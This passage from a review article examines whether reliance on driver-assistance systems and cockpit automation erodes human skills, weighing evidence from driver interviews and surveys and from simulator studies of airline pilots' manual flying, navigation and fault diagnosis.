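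Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios acknowledge that the decline they found was mainly in parking, but they conclude that long-term reliance on assistance can degrade manual driving skills in general. They also describe a process in which a driver eventually loses the skill of keeping a safe distance. None of the quotations shows this. The drivers who talked about speed and distance described what they chose to do with the system on. For example, one set the cruise control to the speed limit but drove 10 km/h slower by hand. The researchers also cite Miller and Boyle's lane-keeping experiment as evidence of declining manual control, but those drivers steered about as well at the end as at the start when they had no screen task.

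### When the parking aid is missing

A driver using a reversing camera still turns the wheel and works the pedals, but judges distance from a screen instead of from the mirrors and a look over the shoulder. Someone who has parked this way for three years has practised steering into spaces almost every day, but has had little practice at judging where the back of the car is without the camera.

The woman with the loan car may have lost some of that ability. She may also have been struggling with an unfamiliar car of a different size. When she says she "used to" park better, it is unclear whether she means before she had a camera or only with one. If a few attempts would have restored her parking, her skill was rusty rather than decayed.

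Other interviewees' mistakes are easier to explain. One was so used to the blind-spot warning that, in a car without it, they took the lack of a signal to mean no vehicle was there. Another forgot that their son's car had no parking sensors and braked just short of a pole. Both were relying on a warning that the car could not give, which is behavioural adaptation; they could still look round and brake. A reminder before setting off would probably have prevented both mistakes, but it would not have helped someone who can no longer judge distance in a mirror.

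Habits also changed when the aids were present. One participant complained that her husband reversed using only the camera, without checking his side mirrors, and another parked much closer to objects than before. A few changes were improvements, such as keeping further back from the car ahead to avoid setting off the collision warning.

Drivers who depend on an aid may still be safer overall for having it, even if they drive or park worse without it. Mbelekani and Bengler (2024), in *User Experience and Behavioural Adaptation Based on Repeated Usage of Vehicle Automation*, cite crash research in which reversing cameras and parking sensors reduced reversing crashes, although some drivers made too little use of them. They also cite research in which people drove more than 6,000 km with a collision warning system and returned to their earlier following behaviour once it was off, so at least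 some changes in habit end when the system is no longer in use.

### Sixteen users of Level 2 automation

Mbelekani and Bengler, of the Technical University of Munich, also surveyed 16 users of Level 2 automation online about the effects of long-term use. Seven had used automation for more than a year, and four for 13 weeks or less. The table shows how many agreed that long-term use affects each aspect of driving.

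| Aspect of driving | Strongly agree | Agree | Disagree or strongly disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving skills | 9 | 5 | 2 |
| Manual steering | 9 | 5 | 2 |
| Manual braking | 7 | 7 | 2 |
| Manual lane keeping | 3 | 10 | 3 |
| Where people look | 2 | 12 | 2 |
| Decisions when driving by hand | 2 | 12 | 2 |
| Temper when driving by hand | 1 | 8 | 7 |

These answers show only what 16 people believe, although Mbelekani and Bengler treat them as showing that automation affects driving ability. The statements refer to "an effect", which could be an improvement, and to people in general rather than the respondents. Only eight respondents thought that long-term use carried risks; five thought it did not, and three did not answer. So at least three people must have believed that automation affects driving skills but saw no risk in using it for years. Others clearly meant a loss of skill. One wrote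 that drivers forget how to control the car themselves in critical situations.

The answers are also nearly the reverse of the experiments' findings. Respondents were most emphatic about steering, which mostly held up in the experiments, and much less emphatic about where people look, which changed within a week in Nottingham and in Miller's study. With so few respondents, the mismatch could be chance. The paper also contains errors. On whether people knew how to use all their car's functions, the text gives ten "no" and six "yes" answers, while the chart shows roughly the opposite.

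### Drivers who come back after a break

MaDSAV, a three-year project by researchers in Salzburg and Luxembourg, looked for evidence among people who had stopped driving altogether. The project started by assuming that relying on semi-autonomous cars would make driving skills deteriorate, according to *Maintaining Driving Skills in semi-Autonomous Vehicles* in TRIMIS, the European Commission's research database. LIST, a Luxembourg research institute, describes the problem as a driver suddenly having to take control after not driving for several years. Few people had used automation for that long, but many had gone years without driving.

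SECAN-Lab's *Driver Questionniares* describes an online questionnaire for frequent drivers and for people who had returned to driving after a long break. The team wanted to find out which skills matter most for safety, which disappear and how soon. They adapted it from two established questionnaires, one on driving behaviour and one that asks drivers to rate their own skills.

*Driver De-Skilling and its Effect for Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2018) reports "a dominance of initial skilling over de-skilling effects", meaning that how well people first learned to drive mattered more than the skill they had lost since. The same team published an earlier paper from the project, *You never forget how to drive*, in 2016.

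If two people stop driving for five years, one after two decades of daily driving and the other three months after passing the test, the second will probably have more trouble on returning. This is true even if both have lost the same amount of skill, because the second had less to begin with. It fits the view that overlearning protects against forgetting. Among the four kinds of decline, the second driver's difficulty mostly belongs with skills that a person never learned.

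Alexander Meschtscherjakov, a member of the Salzburg team, said in scilog's *When the autopilot hands over to the human driver* that the returning drivers felt fairly secure about obeying traffic rules but less so about reacting in dangerous situations. They believed that the physical and perceptual abilities needed to react decline without practice, and they felt uncomfortable when overtaking a lorry, for example.

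Researchers cannot tell from a questionnaire whether drivers lost skill or never had it. Respondents have to remember how well they drove before their break from driving, and nervous or inexperienced drivers may have been more likely to stop. The comparison with frequent drivers would then partly reflect differences that existed before the break.

The Salzburg researchers also ran a simulator experiment. Two groups practised taking over from an automated car, then one group kept practising while the other stopped. The researchers tested both groups after six weeks. They were still analysing the results in June 2018, according to the EU Urban Mobility Observatory's *Autonomous cars require good car drivers* (2018). The experiment can measure how quickly people forget a newly learned takeover routine, but it provides little evidence about skills built over decades of driving.

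Wheels Within Wales' *Use it or lose it* concludes that people who do not drive regularly risk falling back to the level of a novice. It describes a simulator test of three motorists by Britain's Transport Research Laboratory, in partnership with a car-parts retailer. Direct tests of people who have stopped driving would be more useful than their opinions, but establishing this conclusion would take far more than three participants.

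### Is a break like supervising an automated car?

A person who stops driving gets no practice, while a Level 2 driver still watches traffic, chooses when to use the system and usually drives part of the journey by hand. Two years without driving should therefore damage steering and hazard perception more than two years of Level 2 use. If people who have not driven for years recover their skills after an hour on quiet roads, lasting decay in ordinary Level 2 users would be unlikely.

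In other respects, comparing automation to a break from driving may make automation look safer than it is. Returning drivers know they are out of practice and can choose a quiet Sunday morning, drive slowly or book a lesson. The commuter in the fog has to take over at motorway speed within seconds and may feel fully able to do so. People who have stopped driving also can't pick up bad habits from an automated car, such as the long glances at a screen in Miller's experiment.

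Level 3 automation comes closer to a break from manual driving because drivers can stop watching the road, but only during the automated part of each journey. Robotaxi safety drivers come closer still during working hours, though they may drive themselves home every evening. *Human safety drivers in Uber robotaxis could lose skills*, a commentary from Bangor University, applies Bainbridge's argument to them but includes no measurements.

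### How well drivers can judge themselves

Drivers notice some changes much more easily than others. Someone who parks badly without a camera has to try again, or hits a pole, but few people would notice their glances at a screen getting a third of a second longer, as happened in Miller's experiment. Parking may dominate the Australian interviews because bad parking is obvious. Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios suggest instead that people depend most on the features they use most. Both explanations could be true, and interviews alone are not enough to separate them.

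Drivers' self-reports were a poor guide to their actual driving in both the Leeds car-following study and Kaduk and colleagues' experiment, so there is little reason to trust their judgement of subtler changes. Airline pilots have also overrated their own manual flying. In the Munich survey, 14 of the 16 respondents considered themselves proficient with their car's automation in any weather, including at least two of the four newest users.

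The returning drivers who felt secure about traffic rules may also have been overconfident. In a New Zealand study, 535 licensed drivers answered 24 questions on road rules and driving behaviour and got 68% right on average, according to *Concerning gaps in driver knowledge sparks call for licence renewal refreshers*, published by the AA, the country's motoring association. People with more than 40 years of driving did no better or worse than those with one year. The study did not test how people handled a car.

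Drivers can also overstate a decline. Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios warn that interviewees may misremember or give the answer they think is expected. Many people have heard that technology makes drivers lazy, and a driver who believes this may blame the camera for poor parking even if they parked just as badly before using it.

### Which skills to test first

The interviews and surveys suggest first testing how well drivers reverse without a camera, check the blind spot without a warning light, and overtake a slower vehicle on an ordinary road. None of the driving experiments described so far measured these skills separately. Overtaking is especially worth testing because the driver has to judge the speed of oncoming traffic and decide whether there is room, and decision-making seems to fade faster than physical control.

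Researchers could run a cheap parking test by recruiting long-term camera users and similar drivers who have never had a camera, and asking everyone to reverse the same unfamiliar car into a space with the camera covered. The first attempt would show how much people depend on the camera, and ten more would show how quickly they recover. Telling half of the drivers in advance that the camera was covered would help to identify those who did badly only because they were expecting to use it. Camera users might still have been worse at parking to begin with, since people who find it difficult may be more likely to buy a car with a camera.

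Robotaxi companies could avoid this problem by testing safety drivers' manual driving skills when they are hired and again every few months. This would provide the baseline that is missing for private owners, for people whose job is to supervise a car for hours a day.

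## Airline pilots: flying by hand

Airline pilots have worked with automation for decades, and their employers test them in simulators every few months. Researchers have therefore been able to measure how well pilots fly by hand after years of letting automation do most of the flying. They have not yet made the equivalent measurement in drivers.

### What the automation does

An autopilot moves the aircraft's controls to hold a height, heading or path that the pilots have selected, and an autothrottle adjusts the engines to hold a speed. A flight director calculates the same steering but displays it as guidance bars on the instrument that shows pitch and bank, and the pilot moves the controls to follow them. A pilot following a flight director is flying by hand, but a computer has already calculated how much to turn, climb or descend.

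In raw-data flying, the pilot flies without the autopilot or flight director and has to decide what pitch and bank are needed. Researchers usually test this with a landing approach in cloud, using an instrument landing system, in which two radio beams mark the path to the runway. The localizer shows whether the aircraft is left or right of the runway's centreline, and the glide slope shows whether it is above or below the correct descent path. The cockpit display shows each deviation as a marker on a scale of dots. The pilot has to keep both markers centred while watching airspeed, pitch, bank, heading and rate of descent.

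Following the landing beams by hand is harder than steering a car along a lane because a large aircraft responds slowly. Ebbatson (2009), in *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, explains that pilots can directly change only the aircraft's attitude and power, which alter its path after a delay. A pilot who waits for the marker on the display to reach the centre before taking off the correction will overshoot. The beams also narrow towards the runway. On a standard three-degree descent, an error of 0.4 degrees on the glide slope is about 40 metres at a height of 1,000 feet, but only about 11 metres at 270 feet.

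Ebbatson describes an accident at East Midlands airport in England. The crew of an Airbus A321 chose to fly the approach by hand in fairly good weather, but they had not set the flight director to approach mode, so it did not prompt them to descend. When they noticed that they were slightly high, they switched the flight director off and continued on raw data. They had room to correct the error, but the aircraft swung back and forth across the beams, lost too much speed and hit the runway with its tail. Investigators found nothing wrong with the aircraft and judged that the pilot's manual flying skill was inadequate.

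### Long-haul captains against short-haul first officers

One accident cannot show whether a pilot has lost a skill or never had much of it. *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, 2014), from the Technical University of Munich, compared pilots with very different amounts of recent practice. It tested 27 captains who flew the long-haul Airbus A340 and 30 first officers who flew the short-haul A320, all from one European airline. The captains averaged about 15,000 flying hours and the first officers about 3,400, but in the previous 30 days the captains had averaged 3.4 landings and the first officers 16.6. The airline chose the pilots at random and put the sessions on their work schedules, so confident volunteers could not dominate the sample.

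Each pilot flew towards Munich in a simulator at night, with a briefed colleague in the other seat. After they had to abandon their first approach, the autopilot and flight director failed, and they flew the second approach on raw data until they landed. The licensing rules allow deviations of up to one dot on either beam. Seven of the 27 captains (25.9%) exceeded that limit at least once, compared with two of the 30 first officers (6.7%).

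These percentages are based on only nine pilots. By Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, two equally good groups would differ this much about 7% of the time. The average deviations are firmer evidence. Haslbeck and colleagues calculated each pilot's root mean square error, which resembles SDLP but measures deviations from the ideal path, so it also counts a steady offset to one side. The captains' error was 2.5 times the first officers' on the localizer and 2.3 times on the glide slope, differences that would very rarely arise by chance. Most captains still flew within the limits. The captains' largest deviation above the glide slope averaged 0.8 dots, compared with 0.48 for the first officers.

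The two groups differed in much more than recent practice. The captains were 20 years older on average, had left flight school 20 years earlier and flew a much heavier aircraft. In their last two simulator sessions, the captains had mostly practised making command decisions, while the first officers had practised manual flying. The researchers deliberately chose such different groups to find the widest gap in skill, but any of these differences could have contributed to the gap.

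### Crossing rank with fleet

To separate these explanations, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, added short-haul captains and long-haul first officers, which brought the total to 126 pilots. The averages for the four groups were:

| Group | Pilots | Age | Flying hours | Years since flight school | Landings in past 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-haul first officers | 39 | 30 | 3,438 | 6 | 16.1 |
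| Long-haul first officers | 28 | 36 | 7,204 | 12 | 2.4 |
| Short-haul captains | 30 | 43 | 11,276 | 18 | 16.6 |
| Long-haul captains | 29 | 50 | 14,969 | 24 | 3.5 |

The results favoured recent practice over age or time since flight school as the explanation for the gap. The long-haul first officers were seven years younger than the short-haul captains, so they should have flown better if age or time since flight school were the cause. Fleet was the strongest predictor of accuracy, with the long-haul pilots flying less accurately, and age and rank had only minor effects. Recent flying predicted accuracy better than total hours, hours on the aircraft type or years since flight school.

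*Stirring the Pot* (Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar, 2018) is a later analysis of the same flights that examines how the pilots moved the sidestick, the small joystick that controls pitch and roll on these Airbuses. Instructors recommend correcting pitch and roll one at a time, because it is more precise and takes less effort. Between 1,000 and 270 feet, short-haul pilots made pitch and roll inputs simultaneously 28% to 30% of the time, and long-haul pilots 46% to 47%. The percentages for captains and first officers in the same fleet were almost identical. In the same part of the approach, the long-haul pilots' average error on the glide slope was 0.31 to 0.41 dots, depending on how they controlled the aircraft, compared with 0.17 to 0.18 for the short-haul pilots.

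Aircraft type is a confound, because every long-haul pilot flew an A340 and every short-haul pilot an A320. The A340 weighs more than four times as much and flew the final approach at 154 knots, compared with 137 for the A320. Airbus designed the two to handle alike, and Haslbeck and colleagues argued in 2014 that the heavier aircraft might even be steadier in gusts. But *Stirring the Pot* acknowledges that pilots may not be able to hand-fly both types identically, and that its data cannot show how much of the difference in stick movements comes from the aircraft. It would help to test both groups in the same simulator, after giving them time to get used to it.

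The two Munich results are also less independent than they look, because the 126 pilots in the larger study almost certainly include most or all of the 57 in the earlier paper. All 126 came from experiments at a single airline in 2011 and 2013. The larger study analyzes the question better, but it does not show that the result would hold at another airline.

### Pilots of the same aircraft

Ebbatson's experiment avoids the problem of aircraft type because all 66 pilots flew older versions of the Boeing 737 for a British low-cost airline. Their experience ranged from 500 to 17,900 hours. In the past month they had averaged 25 flights but only three extended manual approaches, in which the pilot disconnects the autopilot before or soon after the start of the final descent. Even if each pilot was at the controls for only half of the flights, they flew only about a quarter of their approaches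 this way.

The task was harder than the one in Munich. Pilots flew a raw-data approach in a changing crosswind with one engine shut down, so the aircraft kept pulling towards the dead engine. They were still in cloud at the height where they should have seen the runway, so they had to climb away on the remaining engine. An examiner scored their flying from one to five. About 22% scored one or two, meaning their flying was tolerable but not an example to others. A second examiner independently scored 16 of the flights and disagreed only once about whether a flight belonged in that group.

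Ebbatson then compared the experience of about 50 of the pilots with their recorded flight data. Total flying hours did not predict any aspect of performance. Pilots who had made more manual approaches in the past month held their speed more steadily on the approach, with a correlation of −0.44 after allowing for total hours. Recent practice accounted for about a fifth of the differences in how steadily pilots held their speed. It was also linked to smoother use of the controls. Of 74 measures, 12 were significantly related to recent practice, compared with about four expected by chance. Hours spent on older aircraft with little automation were linked to gentler control movements in parts of the flight, but not to greater accuracy.

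Pilots partly choose how often to fly by hand, and those who are good at it may do it more, so a link between practice and performance does not prove that practice caused the performance. Pilots told Ebbatson that they faced a "catch 22" because hand flying raised their workload and the risk of drifting outside limits, but avoiding it let their skills decay. In 2004, Britain's Civil Aviation Authority encouraged crews to practise manual flying, provided they planned for it and did it in suitable conditions. Pilots' choices are less of a problem for the Munich comparison, because differences in the number of landings come mainly from the route network.

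Ebbatson tested pilots immediately after their annual licence check, which included manual flying and which all of them had passed. This timing helps in judging skill decay because simple rustiness should already have worn off. In the Munich study, pilots had to take over without warning about eight minutes before landing, so some of their errors might have disappeared after one more approach. Neither team tested the same pilots before and after years of automated flying. Both inferred the loss from differences between pilots, although the long-haul pilots had once flown well enough to qualify.

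### Confident pilots below the certification standard

In *Diminishing Skills?*, Gillen (2010), an American airline captain, compared pilots with a fixed standard. During their regular simulator training, 30 pilots from US airlines, 17 captains and 13 first officers, flew five manoeuvres without a flight director, autothrottle or map, and without a briefing beforehand. A certified check pilot graded each manoeuvre from one to five, where four met the standard for an airline transport pilot's licence and three the standard for the basic instrument qualification.

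The average grade for every manoeuvre was below four. The best was 3.2, for take-off, and the worst was below 2.4, for holding, which means flying repeated circuits while waiting for clearance to continue. A grade of two meant a major deviation lasting more than ten seconds.

The pilots had expected to do better. All 30 agreed, 53% strongly, that they could fly a take-off with an engine failure, an instrument approach and a missed approach on raw data alone. Although 79% agreed at least somewhat that their basic instrument skills had faded over time, the pilots seem to have underestimated the decline. In Ebbatson's sample, 77% thought flying an automated aircraft had weakened their manual skills, but 7% thought theirs had improved. Many of that 7% were young pilots still gaining experience on large jets. This fits the findings on self-assessment from driving experiments.

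Falling below a standard does not necessarily mean that a pilot has lost skill. US rules required captains to hold the higher licence (Puentes, 2011, *The Manual Flight Skill of Modern Airline Pilots*), so some of the first officers may never have had to reach grade four. Gillen also had no earlier grades for the same pilots, and tested them on their first attempt.

Gillen's results conflict with the Munich ones on a more important point. The 12 pilots of wide-body aircraft, which mostly fly long routes, did no worse than the 18 narrow-body pilots. Yet Gillen notes that on a typical 20-hour assignment, wide-body pilots might make two landings and narrow-body pilots as many as 15. Gillen suggests that the wide-body pilots' longer experience on older aircraft made up for their lack of recent practice. That is possible, but Ebbatson found little benefit from such experience. Gillen's study could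 easily have missed a moderate difference, because it had a quarter as many pilots as the larger Munich study and used a five-point scale instead of continuous recordings.

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) also found, in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, that pilots' hand-flying skills were mostly intact, even among those who said they seldom practised.

### Fewer flights or more automation?

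The short-haul A320 pilots in *Flying the Needles* flew better than the long-haul A340 pilots mainly, it seems, because they took off and landed far more often. The paper's subtitle attributes the erosion of pilots' skills to flight deck automation, but the two aircraft have very similar cockpits and much the same automation, and the short-haul pilots also used an autopilot for most of each flight. Without an autopilot, A340 pilots would fly by hand for many more hours, but mostly in level cruise, which takes few control movements. They would still make only about three landings a month.

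Long-haul pilots may therefore get little practice at flying by hand for two reasons, which matter differently for cars. They make few flights, and automation does most of the flying on each one. Making few flights is like owning a car and rarely driving it, while relying on automation is like commuting every day in a car that steers itself.

Veillette's 1995 study isolates the effect of automation better. Veillette compared pilots of two versions of the same basic jet, one with traditional dials and little automation, the other with electronic displays and sophisticated automation. In a full flight simulator, the pilots tracked a course and flew an instrument approach by hand. Those used to the automated version strayed significantly further from the ideal path. The pilots did not volunteer, so self-selection cannot explain the result.

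According to Ebbatson, however, Veillette did not record how much each pilot had recently flown by hand, and treated all pilots of the automated version as equally practiced. Their performance varied widely, which suggests that their practice did too. The groups may also have differed in career background. The finding is also three decades old, from a time when most pilots had learned on aircraft with little automation. Pilots who began on automated aircraft might show a larger gap because they never learned to fly by hand as well, which would not be skill decay.

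Ebbatson's study gives some evidence that automation affects skill separately from how often pilots fly, because its pilots flew often but rarely flew an approach without the autopilot. However, Ebbatson controlled for career hours but not for the number of recent flights, so part of the benefit attributed to manual approaches may have come from flying more often.

Puentes looked for signs of either cause in everyday operations, using confidential incident reports that pilots submit to NASA. He counted reports of unstabilised hand-flown approaches, in which the aircraft is too fast, too high or otherwise not settled for landing. These reports were no more common for automated flight decks than for traditional ones, or for international flights than for domestic ones. This is weak evidence that skills are intact, because pilots decide whether to report an incident, and one who no longer notices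 small errors will report fewer of them. Puentes concluded that the reports could not settle the question.

To fully separate the effects of flying rarely from those of relying on autopilot, researchers would need to test four groups of pilots in the same simulator. Two groups would fly often and two rarely, and in each pair one group would fly mostly by hand and the other mostly on autopilot. In a simpler test, researchers would ask some long-haul pilots, chosen at random, to fly every approach by hand for six months while the rest continued as usual. Their number of flights would stay the same, so any improvement would come from using less automation.

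### How far the findings apply to drivers

Pilots and drivers differ in how they qualify, how often they practise and what happens when the automation stops.

| | Airline pilots | Car drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Qualifying | Selection, professional licence and training for each aircraft type | Usually one driving test, with no training on automation |
| Later checks | Two to four simulator sessions a year | Usually none that involve driving |
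| Practice by hand | A few minutes around each take-off and landing, and often with a flight director | Usually part of every trip |
| Time to respond | Often minutes, but seconds in some emergencies | Usually seconds |
| Help | A second pilot and air traffic control | Usually none |

Regular checks should help pilots keep their manual skills better than drivers who get the same amount of practice. The pilots at the Munich airline had four simulator sessions a year. In Britain, Ebbatson describes an airline check every six months and a licence check every year, though these checks covered only a few manual tasks. Puentes reports that American captains typically had to demonstrate emergency manoeuvres every six months and first officers once a year. If some pilots struggle on raw data despite these checks, a driver who gave up manual driving to the same extent would probably do worse, because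 nobody would notice the decline or require any practice.

Checks can also prompt risky practice. In several British incidents that Ebbatson reviewed, experienced pilots had switched off the automation on a passenger flight, apparently to practise for a simulator check they were due to take soon. A driving test for users of automation could likewise lead people to rehearse on busy roads.

Drivers get much more manual practice than long-haul pilots. A long-haul pilot who flies the last five minutes of three landings a month by hand would get 15 minutes of practice, while a commuter who drives by hand for ten minutes on each of 20 working days would get 200. Most drivers with automation therefore get the regular hands-on control that Bainbridge recommended, and in this respect they resemble short-haul pilots more than long-haul ones. Driving skill is also easier to maintain, because a car responds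 almost at once and, in clear weather, the driver can see the lane directly instead of working out its position from several instruments.

Drivers have much less time than pilots, though. In Munich, the pilots had about eight minutes between the failure and the landing, and a colleague to handle the radio. Drivers in the Nottingham commuting experiment had ten seconds in the emergency. A pilot who is slightly out of practice can often spend a minute getting the feel of the aircraft again, but a driver usually cannot, so a smaller loss of skill might matter more in a car.

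What people practise matters as well as how much. Gillen's pilots did best at the take-off, which they normally fly with reference to the basic instruments, and worst at holding, which they almost never fly that way. We would expect this pattern if people keep only the skills they use, although the manoeuvres may simply differ in difficulty. The commuter's ten minutes a day on residential streets would maintain low-speed steering and parking skills, but provide little practice at judging a closing gap at 100 km/h and almost none at doing so in fog.

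## Airline pilots: navigating and finding faults without automation

An airline pilot flying without automation must hold the aircraft on its path while keeping track of where it is, remembering what comes next and noticing when an instrument is wrong. Computers now do much of this mental work too, and pilots seem to lose these mental skills sooner than their skill at handling the controls.

### Four months without practice

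In 1971, Robert Mengelkoch, Jack Adams and Charles Gainer published an experiment on how people forget instrument flying, which means flying without looking outside. The participants were 26 male undergraduates, not working pilots, according to the summary of the original 1960 report in Gardlin and Sitterley's *Degradation of Learned Skills* (1972). After four hours of classes, the students flew the same 50-minute mission once a day in a Link trainer, a mock cockpit. Half had five sessions and half had ten. They then stayed away from the trainer for about 121 days.

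The researchers counted the students' procedural mistakes on their last training flight and on their first flight back. The table shows the increase as a percentage of all possible mistakes.

| Type of procedure | Five sessions | Ten sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Done without having to fly at the same time | 28.2% | 20.9% |
| Done while flying | 10.2% | 11.1% |
| Emergencies | 20.0% | 16.7% |
| All procedures | 20.1% | 16.5% |

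Control of the aircraft suffered less, particularly after longer training. Students with ten training sessions had become measurably worse only at holding airspeed, while those with five had also become worse at holding altitude and bank. Everyone regained their earlier standard of control within two to four flights.

Casner and colleagues see the same pattern in current American rules. A pilot who hasn't flown for almost two years can still fly alone by sight, but may fly on instruments only after practicing within the past six months.

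Control and procedures are not as clearly separate as they seem. Procedures done while flying held up about twice as well as other procedures. Gardlin and Sitterley reject the division into two kinds of task and think that tasks differ mainly in how well organised they are. When a pilot follows a course, each correction follows from the last error, whereas the steps of a checklist may have no obvious connection. Gawron describes a 1978 experiment in which people learned an 83-step procedure for running a painting line and showed no significant loss after 70 days.

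The Illinois students also stopped flying. Airline pilots fly every week and are supposed to check what the automation is doing, which might keep their knowledge fresh.

### Taking the automation away

Casner and colleagues tested this with 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots from US airlines, seven captains and nine first officers, in a simulator at NASA's Ames Research Center. The pilots had volunteered and averaged 17,844 flying hours. Each spent about five hours on the experiment. The simulated flights were around Memphis, where most of the pilots had never flown. The other pilot in the cockpit worked for the researchers and carried out routine requests but offered no advice.

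The first part tested how well the pilots controlled the aircraft. They followed a route already in the flight management computer, which stores the route, tracks the aircraft's position and steers it from one point to the next. They flew the arrival once on autopilot, once by hand with a flight director and autothrottle, and once on raw data. In each condition, the researchers gave each pilot three courses, three speeds and three altitudes to hold, for a total of 48 of each. The table shows how often the pilots strayed too far from them.

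| Error on arrival | Autopilot | By hand with guidance | Raw data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed wrong by more than 10 knots | 8% | 23% | 15% |
| Altitude wrong by more than 300 feet | 2% | 10% | 10% |
| Off course | 0% | 0% | 2% |

These differences were not statistically significant. The pilots made more speed errors with guidance than without it, even though the autothrottle was controlling the speed when they had guidance. The researchers suspect that pilots do not fully understand the autothrottle when they use it without the autopilot. The percentages also don't show how large the errors were. Speed errors averaged 42 knots on raw data, compared with 15 knots with guidance.

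The pilots flew the final approach well on raw data. One strayed completely off the localizer scale and two off the glide slope scale, but they noticed quickly and climbed away to try again.

The missed approach was harder. In this manoeuvre, the pilot climbs away by adding power, raising the nose, retracting the flaps and wheels, and turning onto a new course, all within a short time. The paper's table shows that pilots missed 38% of their assigned speeds on raw data and 6% with guidance. The text reverses these figures, but the table is more plausible because the researchers also say that this busy phase seemed to overwhelm pilots' scanning and control skills. Gawron describes a consistent result from a 1967 comparison of military pilots, in which those who flew only to stay proficient had more deficiencies than those with regular flying duties, especially in tasks that combined hand control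 with a fast flow of information.

Casner and colleagues conclude that the pilots' control skills were largely intact but a little rusty. All 16 pilots reported considerable training early in their careers in flying on raw data, without the flight director. Only two still practised this at least sometimes, although 11 sometimes flew by hand with the flight director on.

### Finding the way

For the navigation test, the researchers took away the flight management computer. Pilots had to use VORs, radio beacons on the ground that show the aircraft's direction from the beacon. The pilot tunes in each beacon, sets a course and, on arrival, checks the chart for the next step. With the computer, pilots enter the whole route before take-off and then watch the aircraft move along a map. All 16 pilots had learned to navigate by VOR, but none still practised it.

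Only one pilot finished the arrival, approach and missed approach without an error. The other 15 could mostly still work the equipment, since just one failed to tune in a beacon and one had trouble reaching it. Their errors came later:

| Task | Pilots who made an error, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Set the final approach course | 4 |
| Stay above the lowest permitted altitude | 3 |
| Identify the point for breaking off the approach | 7 |
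| Fly the published heading afterwards | 6 |

Of the seven pilots who missed the point for breaking off the approach, three announced it at least three nautical miles too early or too late. The other four passed at least two miles to one side of it because they had not set the course printed on their chart. Four pilots also failed to descend to an altitude they had just read aloud from the chart.

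The researchers attribute these errors to poor management of the flight rather than to forgotten button presses. Pilots too rarely looked back at the chart, worked out where they were and decided what had to happen next. The map display shows the plane's position at a glance, and the computer does most of the remaining work.

### Finding the fault

The researchers then switched off the system that warns crews about failures, without telling the pilots, and introduced three instrument faults. In the first two, the altimeter lagged behind the aircraft's true altitude and the heading indicator showed the wrong direction, but other cockpit instruments were still correct. In the third, a blockage made every airspeed reading in the cockpit false. The crew of Air France Flight 447 had faced the same problem in 2009.

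| Fault | Mentioned a problem | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed the fault | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter | 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 left their assigned altitude |
| Heading indicator | 15 | 10 | 9 | 6 left their assigned heading |
| All airspeed readings | 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 triggered the stall warning |

Almost every pilot noticed that something was wrong, but they did worse at finding out what it was and at keeping the aircraft safe in the meantime. All five who did not check another altimeter strayed from their altitude, but so did seven of the 11 who checked.

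A 747's stall warning shakes the control column when the aircraft is flying too slowly, or with its nose too high, for the wings to keep producing enough lift. The usual response is to lower the nose and add thrust. At the first warning, 14 pilots lowered the nose but only five added thrust. Eight pilots got the warning no more than twice, and the others got it four to 13 times.

Lack of practice alone does not explain these results. Seven pilots said their airline training at least sometimes included puzzling instrument readings, but they did no better than the rest. Casner and colleagues suggest that this training covers a few familiar failures and does not teach a general method. In Inside Science's *How Cockpit Computers Prejudice Pilots’ Performance* (2014), Casner adds that pilots are not really taught how to plan an investigation of a fault. If so, some of the weakness is in a skill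 they never fully learned.

### Wandering thoughts

Casner and colleagues studied what pilots do with the attention that automation frees. About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilot to put their current thoughts into one of three categories: the task at hand, something else about the flight, such as planning ahead, or something unrelated. Unrelated thoughts made up 20% of responses on autopilot, 11.7% when flying by hand with guidance, and 6.9% when flying by hand on raw data, without guidance.

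Pilots whose thoughts wandered more made more errors in navigating without the computer, but they did not make more errors in controlling the aircraft. The correlation with navigation errors was 0.56, which means that wandering thoughts accounted for about 30% of the differences between pilots in those errors. With only 16 pilots, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more over the whole session also had more stall warnings when the airspeed readings were false, with a correlation of 0.76.

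The researchers' explanation is that monitoring can itself be practice. A pilot who compares the computer's route with the chart at each point keeps practicing the checks needed to navigate without the computer, while a pilot whose mind wanders does not. If they are right, two pilots with the same hours on autopilot could end up with very different navigation skills.

This is plausible, but the correlation has other possible causes. The researchers measured wandering thoughts on one day and inferred a habit lasting many years. Pilots may have made errors because they were distracted during the test rather than because they had lost skill, though only about 5% of their thoughts were unrelated to the task while the computer was off. Or less conscientious pilots may both daydream more and check their charts less.

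To find out, researchers could teach a randomly chosen half of a group of pilots to monitor actively for a year, and test everyone's navigation before and after. The pilots might not keep it up, though. In a later simulator study by Casner and Jonathan Schooler, a psychologist at UC Santa Barbara, pilots left to monitor an uneventful flight reported unrelated thoughts up to half of the time and often missed events as a result, according to the university.

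### Was it skill decay?

Casner's team tested each pilot once, late in a long career. The study had no record of how well the same pilots navigated by VOR when they used it every day, and no comparison group of equally experienced pilots who had always flown without automation. The pilots may once have been excellent navigators whose skills declined, or some may have made similar mistakes twenty years earlier. The false airspeed readings might have misled almost any pilot.

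The researchers also scored only one attempt at VOR navigation, so some errors may have come from rustiness that a short warm-up would have fixed.

Most of the pilots sometimes flew by hand, but none used VORs, so comparing their hand control with their navigation cannot show by itself that thinking skills fade faster than hand skills. Mengelkoch's experiment is better evidence on this point because the students practised neither kind of skill for four months, but they were beginners who had made at most ten flights.

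Volz (2018), in *Cognitive skill degradation*, taught 59 Iowa State University students to solve flight-planning problems, such as how long a 524-mile trip takes at 125 knots, with an E6-B, a kind of slide rule for pilots. The experiment had both a baseline and a comparison group. It ran for five sessions, two weeks apart, and 46 students completed them all. One group always used the slide rule, another used it at the first and last sessions and a tablet version in between, and a third alternated between the two.

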